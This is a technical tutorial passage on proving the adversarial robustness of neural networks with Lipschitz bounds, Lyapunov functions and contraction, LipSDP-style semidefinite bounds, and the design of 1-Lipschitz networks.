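# Lyapunov stability and Lipschitz bounds as tools for proving robustness of neural networks

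## Lipschitz constants, Lyapunov functions and robustness certificates

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. Most research on robustness concerns classifiers. An image classifier takes an image as a list of pixel values, computes a score for each class, such as "cat" or "truck", and predicts the class with the highest score. Such a network can be accurate on ordinary photographs and still change its prediction when someone alters the pixels by an amount too small to see.

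Two mathematical ideas can be used to prove that no such switch happens within a stated distance of an input. A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function can amplify a change in its input. A Lyapunov function shows that a system that changes over time settles into a state of rest and stays there. Both ideas come from the nineteenth-century study of differential equations. Rudolf Lipschitz used his condition to show when such an equation has exactly one solution, and Aleksandr Lyapunov studied when a solution stays close to its original path after a small disturbance.

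### Why surviving an attack is not a proof

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a network give a wrong answer. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), traces the subject to two groups that worked independently. Battista Biggio, a co-author of the tutorial, and his colleagues showed in 2013 that an attacker can evade a trained classifier by solving a minimization problem to find a harmful change. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers. They offered a first explanation, which was that each layer can enlarge a disturbance, and their upper bounds on that enlargement were very large. Random noise of the same size seldom causes errors, so a network may look reliable in ordinary use even though an attacker can fool it with little computation.

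Researchers mostly use one of two norms to measure how small a change is. The ℓ2 norm is the change's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single coordinate. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates. On a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), shifting every coordinate by 0.01 makes a change with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01 and an ℓ2 norm of about 0.55. Shifting only one coordinate by 0.55 gives the same ℓ2 norm but an ℓ∞ norm 55 times as large. A guarantee must therefore specify both the norm and the largest change it covers, called the perturbation budget ε.

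Testing a network with attacks can overestimate its robustness, because a weak attack may miss perturbations that a better one would find. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) give examples in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own outputs, was a prominent defense until Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner constructed perturbations that defeated it. Soon after a leading machine learning conference announced its accepted papers for 2018, Anish Athalye and colleagues reported that many of the defenses in those papers gave inadequate protection.

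A proof of robustness has to cover every perturbation within the budget, including those that nobody has tried. A certified radius is a distance around an input within which the predicted class provably cannot change. Finding the largest such radius is hard. Guy Katz and colleagues proved that exact verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Practical methods therefore compute a radius that is safe but may be smaller than the largest one. Brau and colleagues stress that being robust and being certifiable are separate properties. A network may be very hard to fool even when there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, since simple geometry gives the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

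Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a particular attack. Only the certified figure guarantees robustness. If 700 of 1,000 test images are correct and certified, and 850 are still classified correctly after an attack, the true robust accuracy is between 70% and 85%. A sharper proof can raise the 70%, and a stronger attack can lower the 85%.

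A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network confidently classifies a truck as a cat, a certified radius guarantees that it will also classify every image within that radius as a cat. Certified robust accuracy therefore counts only correct predictions, so computing it requires labeled test images. For a new image without a label, one can compute the radius but can't check whether the prediction is correct.

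### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

The Lipschitz constant of a function F is the smallest number L such that, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

For a smooth function of one variable, L is the steepest slope on its graph, so f(x) = 3x has the constant 3. The ReLU, whose slope is either 0 or 1, has the constant 1. For multiplication by a matrix, with distances in the ℓ2 norm, L is the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A classifier's final choice of class jumps at the decision boundary and cannot satisfy the inequality, so the constant always refers to the scores from which the network picks the class.

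The other ingredient is the margin m, the gap between the highest score and the second highest. The derivation of the radius takes three steps. Suppose that a perturbation δ changes the input x. By the definition of L, the list of scores, taken as a vector, moves by at most L·‖δ‖₂. Let the top score change by a and some rival's score by b. The gap between these two changes by a − b, and a − b can be no larger in size than √2·√(a² + b²), hence no larger than √2·L·‖δ‖₂. The worst case is the one where the top score falls and the rival rises by the same amount. Since every gap is at least m to begin with, no rival can overtake as long as √2·L·‖δ‖₂ stays below m. The certified radius is therefore

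r = m / (√2·L).

Tsuzuku and colleagues stated the result in this form. Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025), in *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*, use the smaller radius m / (2L), which assumes that each of the two scores can change by the full L·‖δ‖₂. This radius is also valid, but it is about 30% smaller than it needs to be because the two scores cannot both change by the full amount at once. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove more generally that if L is defined using the ℓp norm for both inputs and scores, the factor in the denominator is 2 to the power 1 − 1/p, which equals √2 for ℓ2 and 2 for ℓ∞.

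If a network has L = 1 and its margin on an image is 0.6, the certified radius is 0.6/1.414 = 0.424. This is just above 108/255, or 0.4235, a standard benchmark value of ε for certified image classifiers. The image therefore counts toward certified robust accuracy at that ε if the predicted class is correct. A perturbation of this size could change a single coordinate by 108 of its 255 brightness levels, or all 3,072 coordinates of a small image by just under 2 levels each. Certifying the image takes one run of the network and one division.

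The certified radius depends on the ratio of the margin to L, so a large margin alone does not prove robustness. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 multiplies both the margin and L by 100 and leaves the radius unchanged. Brau and colleagues report an example using one image from the CIFAR-10 benchmark. A standard network, ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2 on this image but lost all of it within a distance of about 0.07. Since a margin can shrink by at most √2·L per unit of distance, this network's Lipschitz constant must be at least about 100. On the same image, a 1-Lipschitz network, which never enlarges the distance between two inputs, had a certified radius of about 0.24, even though its margin was only about 0.34 by the formula.

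Every feedforward network made of standard layers has a finite L, but calculating it exactly is intractable. The product bound, which multiplies the constants of the layers, is easy to compute but can be far too large. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that it was about 40 times too large for one ordinary network. A small L is also not enough on its own. A function that returns the same scores for every image has L = 0 and is perfectly robust, but it is useless as a classifier. A good certified classifier needs both a small, known L and large margins on real images, and meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet.

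Researchers usually compare these methods with two others. The first, adversarial training, runs an attack on each training example, within the budget ε, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed version. Because the attack only approximates the worst case, the method yields no certificate, and the trained network's robustness is known only from further attacks.

Randomized smoothing runs any existing classifier on many copies of the input with Gaussian noise added and returns the most common output class. It yields a certified radius, which is larger when more of the outputs agree, but the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability and each prediction requires many runs of the network.

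### Equilibria, Lyapunov functions and contraction

The second tool applies to systems that change over time. A differential equation dx/dt = f(x) gives the rate at which the state x changes, and so determines a path from every starting state. In some networks, the hidden state follows a learned equation of this kind. A controller and the machine it steers also form such a system. An equilibrium is a state where f(x) = 0, so a system that starts there stays there.

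The simplest stable example is dx/dt = −x. Its equilibrium is 0, and the path from x₀ is x₀·e^(−t), which decays to 0 from either side. Here the solution is available in closed form. For most systems it is not, and Lyapunov's method makes it unnecessary. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state; it is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and it decreases along every path. For the example, V = x² will do. By the chain rule,

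dV/dt = 2x · dx/dt = −2x²,

which is negative everywhere except at 0. The system runs downhill on V and can come to rest only at the bottom. The calculation uses the equation alone, never its solution. For a system that moves in discrete steps the requirement is the same, with V falling from each step to the next.

A Lyapunov function V also confines the system's paths. Since V cannot rise, a path that starts where V ≤ c stays where V ≤ c. When V decreases only in part of the space, as is normal with several equilibria, this argument requires the set V ≤ c to lie inside that part. Consider dx/dt = x − x³, with equilibria at −1, 0 and 1. The region of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting states from which the system converges to it. For the equilibrium at 1, this region is the positive numbers, while all negative starting states converge to −1. The function V = (x − 1)² changes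 at the rate −2x(x + 1)(x − 1)², which is negative for all positive x other than 1. The sets V ≤ c are intervals centred on 1, and those containing only positive numbers lie between 0 and 2. This V therefore proves convergence for starting states between 0 and 2 but leaves those above 2 undecided, although they converge too. Lyapunov certificates are conservative in the same way as Lipschitz certificates, since the property they prove may also hold outside the region they cover.

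Lyapunov's method compares a path with an equilibrium, but robustness to perturbation involves comparing two paths, one starting from the clean input and one from the altered input. The relevant property is contraction. A system is contracting if any two of its paths, driven by the same external input, approach each other exponentially. In dx/dt = −x, the distance between two paths shrinks as e^(−t), so the system contracts at rate 1.

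Neither of the two kinds of stability implies the other. Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, give the equation dx/dt = −x + e^t, whose paths converge on one another but all go to infinity, with no equilibrium. Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021), in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*, give the double pendulum as an example of the reverse. Its energy is a Lyapunov function in the weak sense that it never increases, which keeps the motion bounded, but after a large initial swing the motion is chaotic and neighboring paths diverge. They warn that standard recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, can do the same within their bounded range. Proving that a network's state stays bounded therefore does not prove that small perturbations stay small.

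### How contraction gives a Lipschitz bound

The two tools meet when the distance between two paths itself serves as a Lyapunov function. Let x(t) and y(t) be two paths of dx/dt = f(x), and suppose that there is a number c > 0 such that, for every pair of states,

(f(x) − f(y)) · (x − y) ≤ −c · ‖x − y‖₂².

In words, the difference between the two velocities always has a component that pulls the states together. Take V = ‖x − y‖₂². Its rate of change is twice the left-hand side, so dV/dt ≤ −2c·V. Integrating this and taking the square root, as Ehrhardt and colleagues do, gives

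‖x(t) − y(t)‖₂ ≤ e^(−ct) · ‖x(0) − y(0)‖₂.

This inequality means that the function taking the starting state to the state at time t has a Lipschitz constant of at most e^(−ct), which is below 1. The Lyapunov argument about pairs of paths therefore gives the Lipschitz bound used in the radius formula.

The more useful case is a system that receives an input u throughout, dx/dt = F(x, u). Suppose that it contracts at rate c for every fixed u, and that changing u by some amount changes the velocity by at most ℓ times as much. Davydov and Bullo (2024), in *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning*, state the resulting bound. The distance between two paths is at most

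e^(−ct) · ‖x(0) − y(0)‖ + (ℓ/c) · (1 − e^(−ct)) · (largest difference between the two inputs so far).

The first term is the influence of the starting states, which decays to zero. The second is the influence of the inputs, which is at most ℓ/c times the difference between them. If both paths begin at the same state, the map from input to state therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most ℓ/c. The system is more robust when paths converge faster (larger c) and when the input affects the velocity less (smaller ℓ).

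For example, the system dx/dt = −4x + 2u, with an image supplied as a constant input u, has c = 4 and ℓ = 2. The Lipschitz constant from image to state is therefore at most 0.5, which agrees with the state settling at u/2. If a last layer with spectral norm 2 turns the state into scores, the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and a margin of 0.6 certifies a radius of 0.424, as before.

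Control engineers call the Lipschitz constant from input signal to output signal the incremental ℓ2 gain. *React to Surprises* (2025), a paper on neural feedback controllers, distinguishes it from finite-gain stability, a weaker and more familiar property. Finite gain limits how large the output can be for an input of a given size, but it doesn't limit how much the outputs can differ for two nearly identical inputs, and an adversary exploits that difference.

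### Why perfect stability defeats classification

Too much contraction prevents a network from telling classes apart. Consider a contracting system that takes an image as its starting state, with the class read from its final state. As the system runs, the factor e^(−ct) tends to zero, so the differences between a cat and a truck vanish along with the perturbation. Ehrhardt and colleagues note that a contracting system of the form dx/dt = f(x) has exactly one equilibrium and that all trajectories converge to it, so the network is stable but gives every image the same class.

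Stopping the system early, at time T, does not solve the problem. By then the system has shrunk the distance between any two images by a factor of at least e^(cT), so the last layer has to magnify the state by about as much to tell their classes apart, which cancels the robustness gained. Requiring only that distances never grow avoids the collapse and leads to 1-Lipschitz networks. A designer who wants the system to converge has two options.

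One option is to let the input keep driving the system, as u does in the example above. The state then settles at a point that depends on the image but not on the initial state, and the ratio ℓ/c limits how far a perturbation can shift that point.

The other is to keep the image as the starting state and give the system several equilibria, one or more for each class. For example, the equation dx/dt = x − x³ classifies single numbers, with the equilibrium at 1 representing "positive" and the one at −1 representing "negative". A starting state of 0.4 ends at 1 after any perturbation smaller than 0.4, and a Lyapunov function around 1 can prove this. No contraction bound can hold across the whole space, because the starting states 0.05 and −0.05 are 0.1 apart and end 2 apart. The certified radius in such a design depends on how far each input is from the edge of its region of attraction, and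 a proof that the equilibria are stable does not establish that distance.

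## Bounding the Lipschitz constant of a trained network with LipSDP

The formula for the certified radius stays valid if L is replaced by any larger number, but the radius shrinks. Certifying a trained network therefore requires an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, preferably a tight one. The oldest such bound is the product bound, which Szegedy and colleagues used in their 2013 explanation of adversarial examples. LipSDP, a method from 2019, analyzes all layers together and usually gives a smaller bound, but it requires much more computation.

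### The product bound

If one function enlarges distances by at most a factor of 3 and a second by at most a factor of 2, then applying one after the other enlarges them by at most 6. A fully connected layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a fixed vector called the bias, and applies an activation function such as the ReLU to each coordinate. The bias cancels in the difference between two outputs, and the ReLU has the constant 1, so the layer's constant is at most the spectral norm of W. A network with weight matrices W0, W1, …, Wℓ therefore satisfies

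L ≤ ‖W0‖ · ‖W1‖ · … · ‖Wℓ‖.

Other activation functions have their own Lipschitz constants, and errors in these constants multiply across layers. Luo and colleagues point out that earlier work gave the constant of the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, as 1 when it is 1/4. In a network with five sigmoid layers, this error alone makes the product bound 1,024 times larger than necessary.

Even with the right constants, the product bound is usually loose, because the direction that one layer stretches most is seldom the direction that the next layer stretches most. For example, if one matrix doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next matrix does the opposite, each has spectral norm 2 and the product bound is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged. ReLUs make the bound looser still, because a neuron that outputs zero passes on no change. Training can make the product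 bound nearly tight, and most 1-Lipschitz networks rely on this. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) studies the use of the product bound in training.

### Why nobody computes the exact constant

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, each hidden neuron is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. As long as the pattern of on and off neurons stays the same, the network multiplies its input by the matrix W1·D·W0 and adds a constant, where D is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros recording the pattern. The exact Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of W1·D·W0 over all patterns that some region of inputs produces. A network with 100 hidden neurons can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ such patterns, about 10³⁰.

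Aladin Virmaux and Kevin Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size, and probably none exists. Ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin note in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) that the problem is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks.

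Virmaux and Scaman also proposed an estimate, SeqLip, which searches greedily for the worst activation pattern. The search can miss it, so the estimate may fall below the true constant. SeqLip therefore can't be used for certification, because an L that is too small gives a certified radius that is too large.

### Deriving LipSDP

In *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) ignore the exact shape of the activation function and use only a limit on its slope. Anything proved from this limit alone also holds for the real network.

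Let f(x) = W1·φ(W0·x + b0) + b1 be a network with one hidden layer, and let Δx = x − y be the difference between two inputs x and y. The biases cancel when we subtract, so the values entering the hidden neurons differ by Δv = W0·Δx and the outputs differ by Δf = W1·Δz, where Δz is the difference between the values leaving the hidden neurons.

Suppose that the slope of φ between any two points lies between 0 and 1, as it does for the ReLU, the sigmoid and tanh. For each neuron i, Δzᵢ then lies between 0 and Δvᵢ, which one can write as a single inequality:

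Δzᵢ · (Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ) ≥ 0.

Multiply this by 2tᵢ, where tᵢ is any nonnegative number, and add up the results for all neurons. With the numbers tᵢ on the diagonal of a matrix T, the sum is

S = 2 · Δzᵀ·T·(W0·Δx − Δz) ≥ 0.

The goal is to show that ‖Δf‖² ≤ ρ·‖Δx‖² for some number ρ. Suppose that one can choose T and ρ such that

‖W1·Δz‖² − ρ·‖Δx‖² + S ≤ 0

for all vectors Δx and Δz whatsoever, including combinations that the network never produces. For the combinations that it does produce, S is at least 0, so the other two terms must add up to at most 0. That is the goal, and it gives L ≤ √ρ.

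The left-hand side contains only squares and products of the entries of Δx and Δz, so it corresponds to a symmetric matrix. It is never positive exactly when that matrix has no positive eigenvalue, written ⪯ 0. With the two rows of blocks separated by a semicolon, the test is

[ −ρI, W0ᵀT ; TW0, W1ᵀW1 − 2T ] ⪯ 0.

This matrix is linear in the unknowns ρ and T, so finding the smallest ρ that passes the test is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard software solves to its global minimum. For deeper networks, the matrix gains a row and a column of blocks for every hidden layer. The test is sufficient for the bound but not necessary, so the smallest ρ does not in general give the exact constant, as *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) stresses.

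Control engineers prove stability in the same way. They use the name S-procedure for adding a weighted inequality to the one they want to prove, and ul Abdeen and colleagues trace the procedure to a 1971 paper by V. A. Yakubovich. Consider a system whose velocity depends on its state partly linearly and partly through activation functions. If Δx is the difference between two of its paths and V = ‖Δx‖², then dV/dt is again quadratic in Δx and Δz. The system is contracting if dV/dt + S is negative for all nonzero vectors, which can again be checked from the eigenvalues of a matrix. LipSDP replaces dV/dt with ‖Δf‖² − ρ·‖Δx‖². Researchers also apply the stability version to recurrent networks.

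The bounds are also useful in control. The Lipschitz constant of a neural network controller limits how strongly the controller reacts to a change in the machine's state. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) builds LipSDP and one of its faster successors into stability conditions for feedback loops with such controllers.

### Two examples by hand

The absolute value function is a small ReLU network, since |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x). Its first weight matrix is the column (1, −1) and its second is the row (1, 1). Both have spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2, twice the true Lipschitz constant of 1.

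For LipSDP, choose T = I and ρ = 1. The expression to test becomes

(Δz₁ + Δz₂)² − Δx² + 2Δz₁(Δx − Δz₁) + 2Δz₂(−Δx − Δz₂),

which simplifies to −(Δx − Δz₁ + Δz₂)². A negative square is never positive, so the test succeeds and L ≤ 1. Here LipSDP is exact, and the product bound is twice too large.

Changing one sign removes this advantage. The function relu(x) − relu(−x) equals x, again with the true constant 1, and the product bound is again 2. Take Δx = 1, Δz₁ = 1 and Δz₂ = −1, as would happen if both neurons had slope 1 at once. Both slope inequalities hold with equality, so S = 0 for every choice of T. This leaves 4 − ρ, so ρ must be at least 4. The choice T = 2I, ρ = 4 is feasible, so LipSDP gives a bound of 2, the same as the product bound.

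In the real network, one neuron switches off exactly where the other switches on, so their slopes always add up to 1. LipSDP constrains each slope separately and ignores this relation. This did not loosen the bound for |x|, because the output there depends on the difference between the two slopes, which cannot exceed 1 even when they vary independently.

The missing connection depends on the biases. The function relu(x + 1) − relu(1 − x) has the same weight matrices, but between −1 and 1 both neurons are active and its slope is 2. Since the LipSDP matrix contains no biases, any bound it yields must hold for every choice of biases, so 2 is the smallest bound it can give for these weights. A sharper bound for the function x has to use the biases, as the local methods described below do.

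### The first experiments

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions that differ in the allowed form of T. LipSDP-Neuron is the version derived above, with one free weight per neuron. LipSDP-Layer uses a single weight for all neurons in a layer, which is faster but gives a looser bound. LipSDP-Network adds terms that couple pairs of neurons and was meant to be the most accurate.

"Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks" reports running times on a 9-core machine with 16 GB of memory. For a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds and LipSDP-Layer took 3. With 3,000 neurons, they took 735 and 473 seconds. For deep networks, the paper splits the network into pieces of five layers, bounds each piece and multiplies the bounds, which loses some accuracy at every split. Bounding a network of 500 layers with 100 neurons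 each took about 12 minutes with LipSDP-Neuron and 4 minutes with LipSDP-Layer.

The tests of the bounds' accuracy used networks with five hidden layers, trained to over 97% accuracy on MNIST, a benchmark of small gray images of handwritten digits. LipSDP-Neuron gave smaller values than SeqLip and than CPLip, a bound by Patrick Combettes and Jean-Christophe Pesquet that takes exponentially more computation as depth grows. Networks trained to resist perturbations had clearly smaller bounds than ordinary ones.

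Fazlyab and colleagues also concluded that their bounds almost coincide with the true constants. They compared the bounds with the spectral norm of the product of all weight matrices, ‖Wℓ···W1·W0‖, which they took to be a lower bound on the true constant. The norm is guaranteed to be a lower bound only if some input puts every neuron at slope 1. For example, when the function x is written as relu(x) − relu(−x), the norm is 2, although the true constant is 1. The comparison does show that LipSDP can hardly be improved on those networks without using the biases, because its bound can never fall below that norm.

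### The error in LipSDP-Network

A year later, Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, showed that LipSDP-Network can certify false bounds. Their counterexample is a network with two hidden tanh neurons that computes tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5, which resembles a cosine near zero and has a steepest slope close to 1. With a coupling matrix T that LipSDP-Network allows, the blocks TW0 vanish and the lower right block becomes −T. The test then succeeds for every positive ρ, so it certifies Lipschitz bounds arbitrarily close to zero for this network.

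The fault is in the coupling inequality for pairs of neurons. The proof treats the changes in two neurons as if both started from the same point on their shared activation function. They can start from different points, and a neuron's response to a change in input depends on where it starts. Pauli and colleagues give an example with two ReLU neurons. The first neuron's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and its output stays at 0, while the second's input rises from 0 to 1 and its output rises by 1. Subtracting the second neuron's changes from the first's gives 0.5 for the inputs and −1 for the outputs. Their ratio is −2, but the inequality requires a ratio between 0 and 1.

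When T is diagonal, the derivation uses only inequalities for single neurons, so LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer remain valid. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reaches the same bounds as LipSDP faster by exploiting the many zero blocks in the matrix, but it repeats the mistake by keeping the option of coupling neurons. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) left this method out of their comparisons in *ECLipsE* because its bounds are valid only when τ = 0.

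### Solving the problem one layer at a time

LipSDP becomes slow because it handles the whole network in a single matrix. Xu and Sivaranjani estimate that, for n hidden layers of m neurons each, the computation required is on the order of n⁴m⁴, so doubling the depth multiplies the work by 16. Their method, ECLipsE, reduces this to the order of nm⁴.

It relies on the fact that each layer interacts directly only with its neighbors, so nonzero blocks appear only on the diagonal of the matrix and right beside it. A matrix of this form passes the test exactly when a chain of small matrices does. With the weight matrices numbered from W1 to Wₙ₊₁, and with a diagonal matrix Λᵢ in the role of T for layer i, the chain is

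M₀ = I,  Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ · Λᵢ·Wᵢ·Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹·Wᵢᵀ·Λᵢ.

Every Mᵢ must have only positive eigenvalues. Mᵢ contains all the information about earlier layers that the calculations for later layers use, and the final bound is the square root of the spectral norm of Wₙ₊₁·Mₙ⁻¹·Wₙ₊₁ᵀ.

Everything up to this point is exact, and the approximation comes from the choice of Λᵢ. LipSDP optimizes all the Λᵢ together, while ECLipsE chooses them in order, using information from only one layer ahead and solving a small semidefinite program each time. A second version, ECLipsE-Fast, does not use later layers. It sets Λᵢ to cI, where c is 2 divided by the spectral norm of Wᵢ·Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹·Wᵢᵀ, so it needs no optimization. Its running time grows as nm³.

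For the function |x|, W1·W1ᵀ has spectral norm 2, so ECLipsE-Fast sets Λ₁ = I and gives a Lipschitz bound of √2, about 1.41. ECLipsE also uses the second weight matrix to choose Λ₁, which moves Λ₁ toward 2I and tightens the bound to the exact value, 1.

Xu and Sivaranjani compared the methods on a laptop, allowing up to 15 minutes per bound. They used ReLU networks with random weights and scaled each layer to a spectral norm drawn at random between 0.4 and 1.8.

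| Layers × neurons per layer | Product bound | LipSDP-Neuron | ECLipsE | LipSDP-Layer | ECLipsE-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 20 | 3.17 | 2.48 (6.7 s) | 2.49 (1.4 s) | 2.81 (5.9 s) | 2.83 (0.002 s) |
| 20 × 80 | 4.02 | 3.08 (303 s) | 3.08 (28 s) | 3.53 (125 s) | 3.54 (0.05 s) |
| 50 × 20 | 49.7 | 18.9 (83 s) | 19.0 (17 s) | 30.8 (24 s) | 30.9 (0.006 s) |
| 100 × 100 | 95.3 | over 15 min | 57.7 (189 s) | over 15 min | 74.6 (0.19 s) |

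Fixing the layers in order reduces accuracy very little. Each of the two fast methods stays within about 1% of its slower counterpart wherever both finished. Compared with the product bound, LipSDP-Neuron makes the certified radius 1.3 times as large on the smallest network in the table and 2.6 times as large on the 50-layer network. These networks have random weights, so the figures are weak evidence of how much a trained network would gain.

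CPLip gave still smaller values, almost exactly half of LipSDP-Layer's on every network it could handle, whatever the depth or width. This seems to contradict the earlier result on MNIST, but such a constant ratio looks more like a difference in scaling between the two programs than a sharper method. CPLip took 615 seconds for 20 layers of 40 neurons and did not finish with 30 layers.

Layer width still limits these methods. On 50-layer networks with a 30-minute time limit, ECLipsE failed once the layers reached 300 neurons, while ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds for layers of 1,000. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) concludes that methods of this family still scale much worse than the product bound, which only requires computing the spectral norm of each layer.

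### Using the inequality during training

One can also apply the test during training to lower the bound along with the errors. The weights then become unknowns too. The matrix contains the product T·W0, so the problem is no longer convex when both factors are free. Pauli and colleagues kept T fixed and alternated between ordinary training steps and semidefinite programs that adjust the weights to keep the bound small.

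Ul Abdeen and colleagues removed the need to fix T. Their method, Lip-Loop, rewrites the network so that the activation slopes lie between −1 and 1, then replaces T with its inverse and the weights with suitable products. The Lipschitz condition is convex in these new variables, but the full training problem is still nonconvex because of the training loss and the link between the old and new variables. The procedure is therefore not guaranteed to find the best network.

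On MNIST, an ordinary network reached 96.5% accuracy with a bound of 140.6. The method of Pauli and colleagues gave 96.3% and 13.2, and Lip-Loop gave 97.1% and 9.8. Lip-Loop's smaller bound does not by itself show greater robustness, because dividing all of the ordinary network's scores by 14 would shrink its bound about as much without changing any certified radius. The training loss, which increases when margins shrink, rose from 0.10 to 0.18. Ul Abdeen and colleagues report neither margins nor certified robust accuracy, so their results do not show how much robustness Lip-Loop adds.

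RS-LMI, a second method for larger networks, gives each layer its own condition and checks it only on a random low-dimensional projection. On CIFAR-10, it reached 83.1% accuracy with a bound of 13.6 in 18 minutes, using 0.24 GB of memory. LipDiff, a reformulation of LipSDP suited to ordinary training software, reached 80% accuracy with a bound of 14.8 in 46 minutes, using 60 GB. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, RS-LMI's bound was 65,464, so a margin of 1 certifies a radius of about 0.00001.

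There are two reasons for caution about RS-LMI. First, it relies on a theorem that LipSDP's bound equals the product of the spectral norms whenever the activation has Lipschitz constant 1. This theorem is false, since a network computing |x| can have a LipSDP bound of 1 and a product of 2. RS-LMI therefore reports only the product bound, made small by training. Second, that bound holds only "with high probability" over the choice of projection. This guarantee assumes that the projection is chosen independently of the weights, but RS-LMI draws the projection once and then trains the weights against it, so a layer may come to stretch directions that the projection leaves out. Computing the true spectral norms after training would remove this uncertainty with little extra computation.

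### Local bounds

All the bounds so far are global, meaning that a single constant holds for every pair of inputs, however far apart. Certifying one image only requires a Lipschitz bound on a ball around that image, and the local constant there can be much smaller than the global one.

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) extended their layer-by-layer method to this case in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*. The user supplies an input and a radius δ. The program runs the network, including its biases, on that input to find the value entering each neuron. At each layer, it also bounds how fast these values can change with the input. If a value is 3 at the supplied input and changes at most 4 times as fast as the input, it stays between 1 and 5 within a radius of 0.5. That range is entirely positive, so a ReLU's slope there is exactly 1. If the range is entirely negative, the slope is exactly 0, and only a neuron whose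 range includes zero keeps the full slope interval from 0 to 1. For smooth functions such as tanh, the interval narrows gradually as the range shrinks. The program then uses the narrower intervals to bound the next layer. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrowing an interval never makes the optimal bound worse.

This fixes the second example above in some regions. On the ball of radius 0.5 around x = 1, the first neuron of relu(x) − relu(−x) is always on and the second is always off, so the local bound is 1, which is exact. On the ball of the same radius around x = 0.1, both neurons can switch, and the bound is 2 again.

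A local bound holds only inside its ball, so the certified radius is the smaller of δ and m/(√2·L), where L is now the local bound. Suppose an image has a margin of 0.6 and the network has a global bound of 2 and a local bound of 1 for δ = 0.5. The certified radius is 0.212 with the global bound and 0.424 with the local one. With δ = 0.3, the local bound might be smaller, but the certified radius could not exceed 0.3, so finding the largest radius may require trying several values of δ.

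As the ball shrinks, the local constant approaches the spectral norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of the network's partial derivatives, at the ball's center. Standard software computes that norm quickly, but it is not an upper bound for the points around the center. In Xu and Sivaranjani's experiments, their bound came close to the Jacobian's norm on small balls, and it is a proven upper bound on the whole ball. However, their method has to solve every layer's matrix problem again for each input, whereas a global constant has to be computed only once.

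## Building feedforward networks with a Lipschitz constant of one

Ordinary training increases margins without limiting how strongly the network amplifies perturbations, so even the exact Lipschitz constant, computed after training, may certify only tiny radii. Many designers therefore choose a Lipschitz bound first and restrict training to networks that satisfy it. The usual choice is 1, because a composition of 1-Lipschitz layers is itself 1-Lipschitz. Certifying an image then requires no semidefinite program, and the certified radius is the margin divided by √2.

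### Limits on spectral norms from Lyapunov theory

In *Robust Design of Deep Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff tried to use control theory to derive limits on each layer. In their earlier *Connecting Lyapunov Control Theory to Adversarial Attacks* (2019), they considered a much weaker adversary who shifts every input coordinate by the same amount.

They treat each layer as a nonlinear system with an input u and an output y. The weights play the role of the state and training supplies the dynamics, but the analysis then sets training aside and uses only the finished layer's map from input to output. Let Δu be the difference between two inputs and Δy the difference between the outputs. The layer should satisfy, for chosen numbers δ and ν,

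Δu·Δy − δ·‖Δy‖² − ν·‖Δu‖² ≥ 0.

Control engineers call such a system dissipative. They read the left side as energy supplied from outside, and a Lyapunov function measures how much of it the system has stored. When δ and ν are positive, the condition implies a Lipschitz bound. The product Δu·Δy is at most ‖Δu‖²/(2δ) + δ·‖Δy‖²/2, and inserting this gives

‖Δy‖² ≤ (1/δ² + 2ν/δ) · ‖Δu‖².

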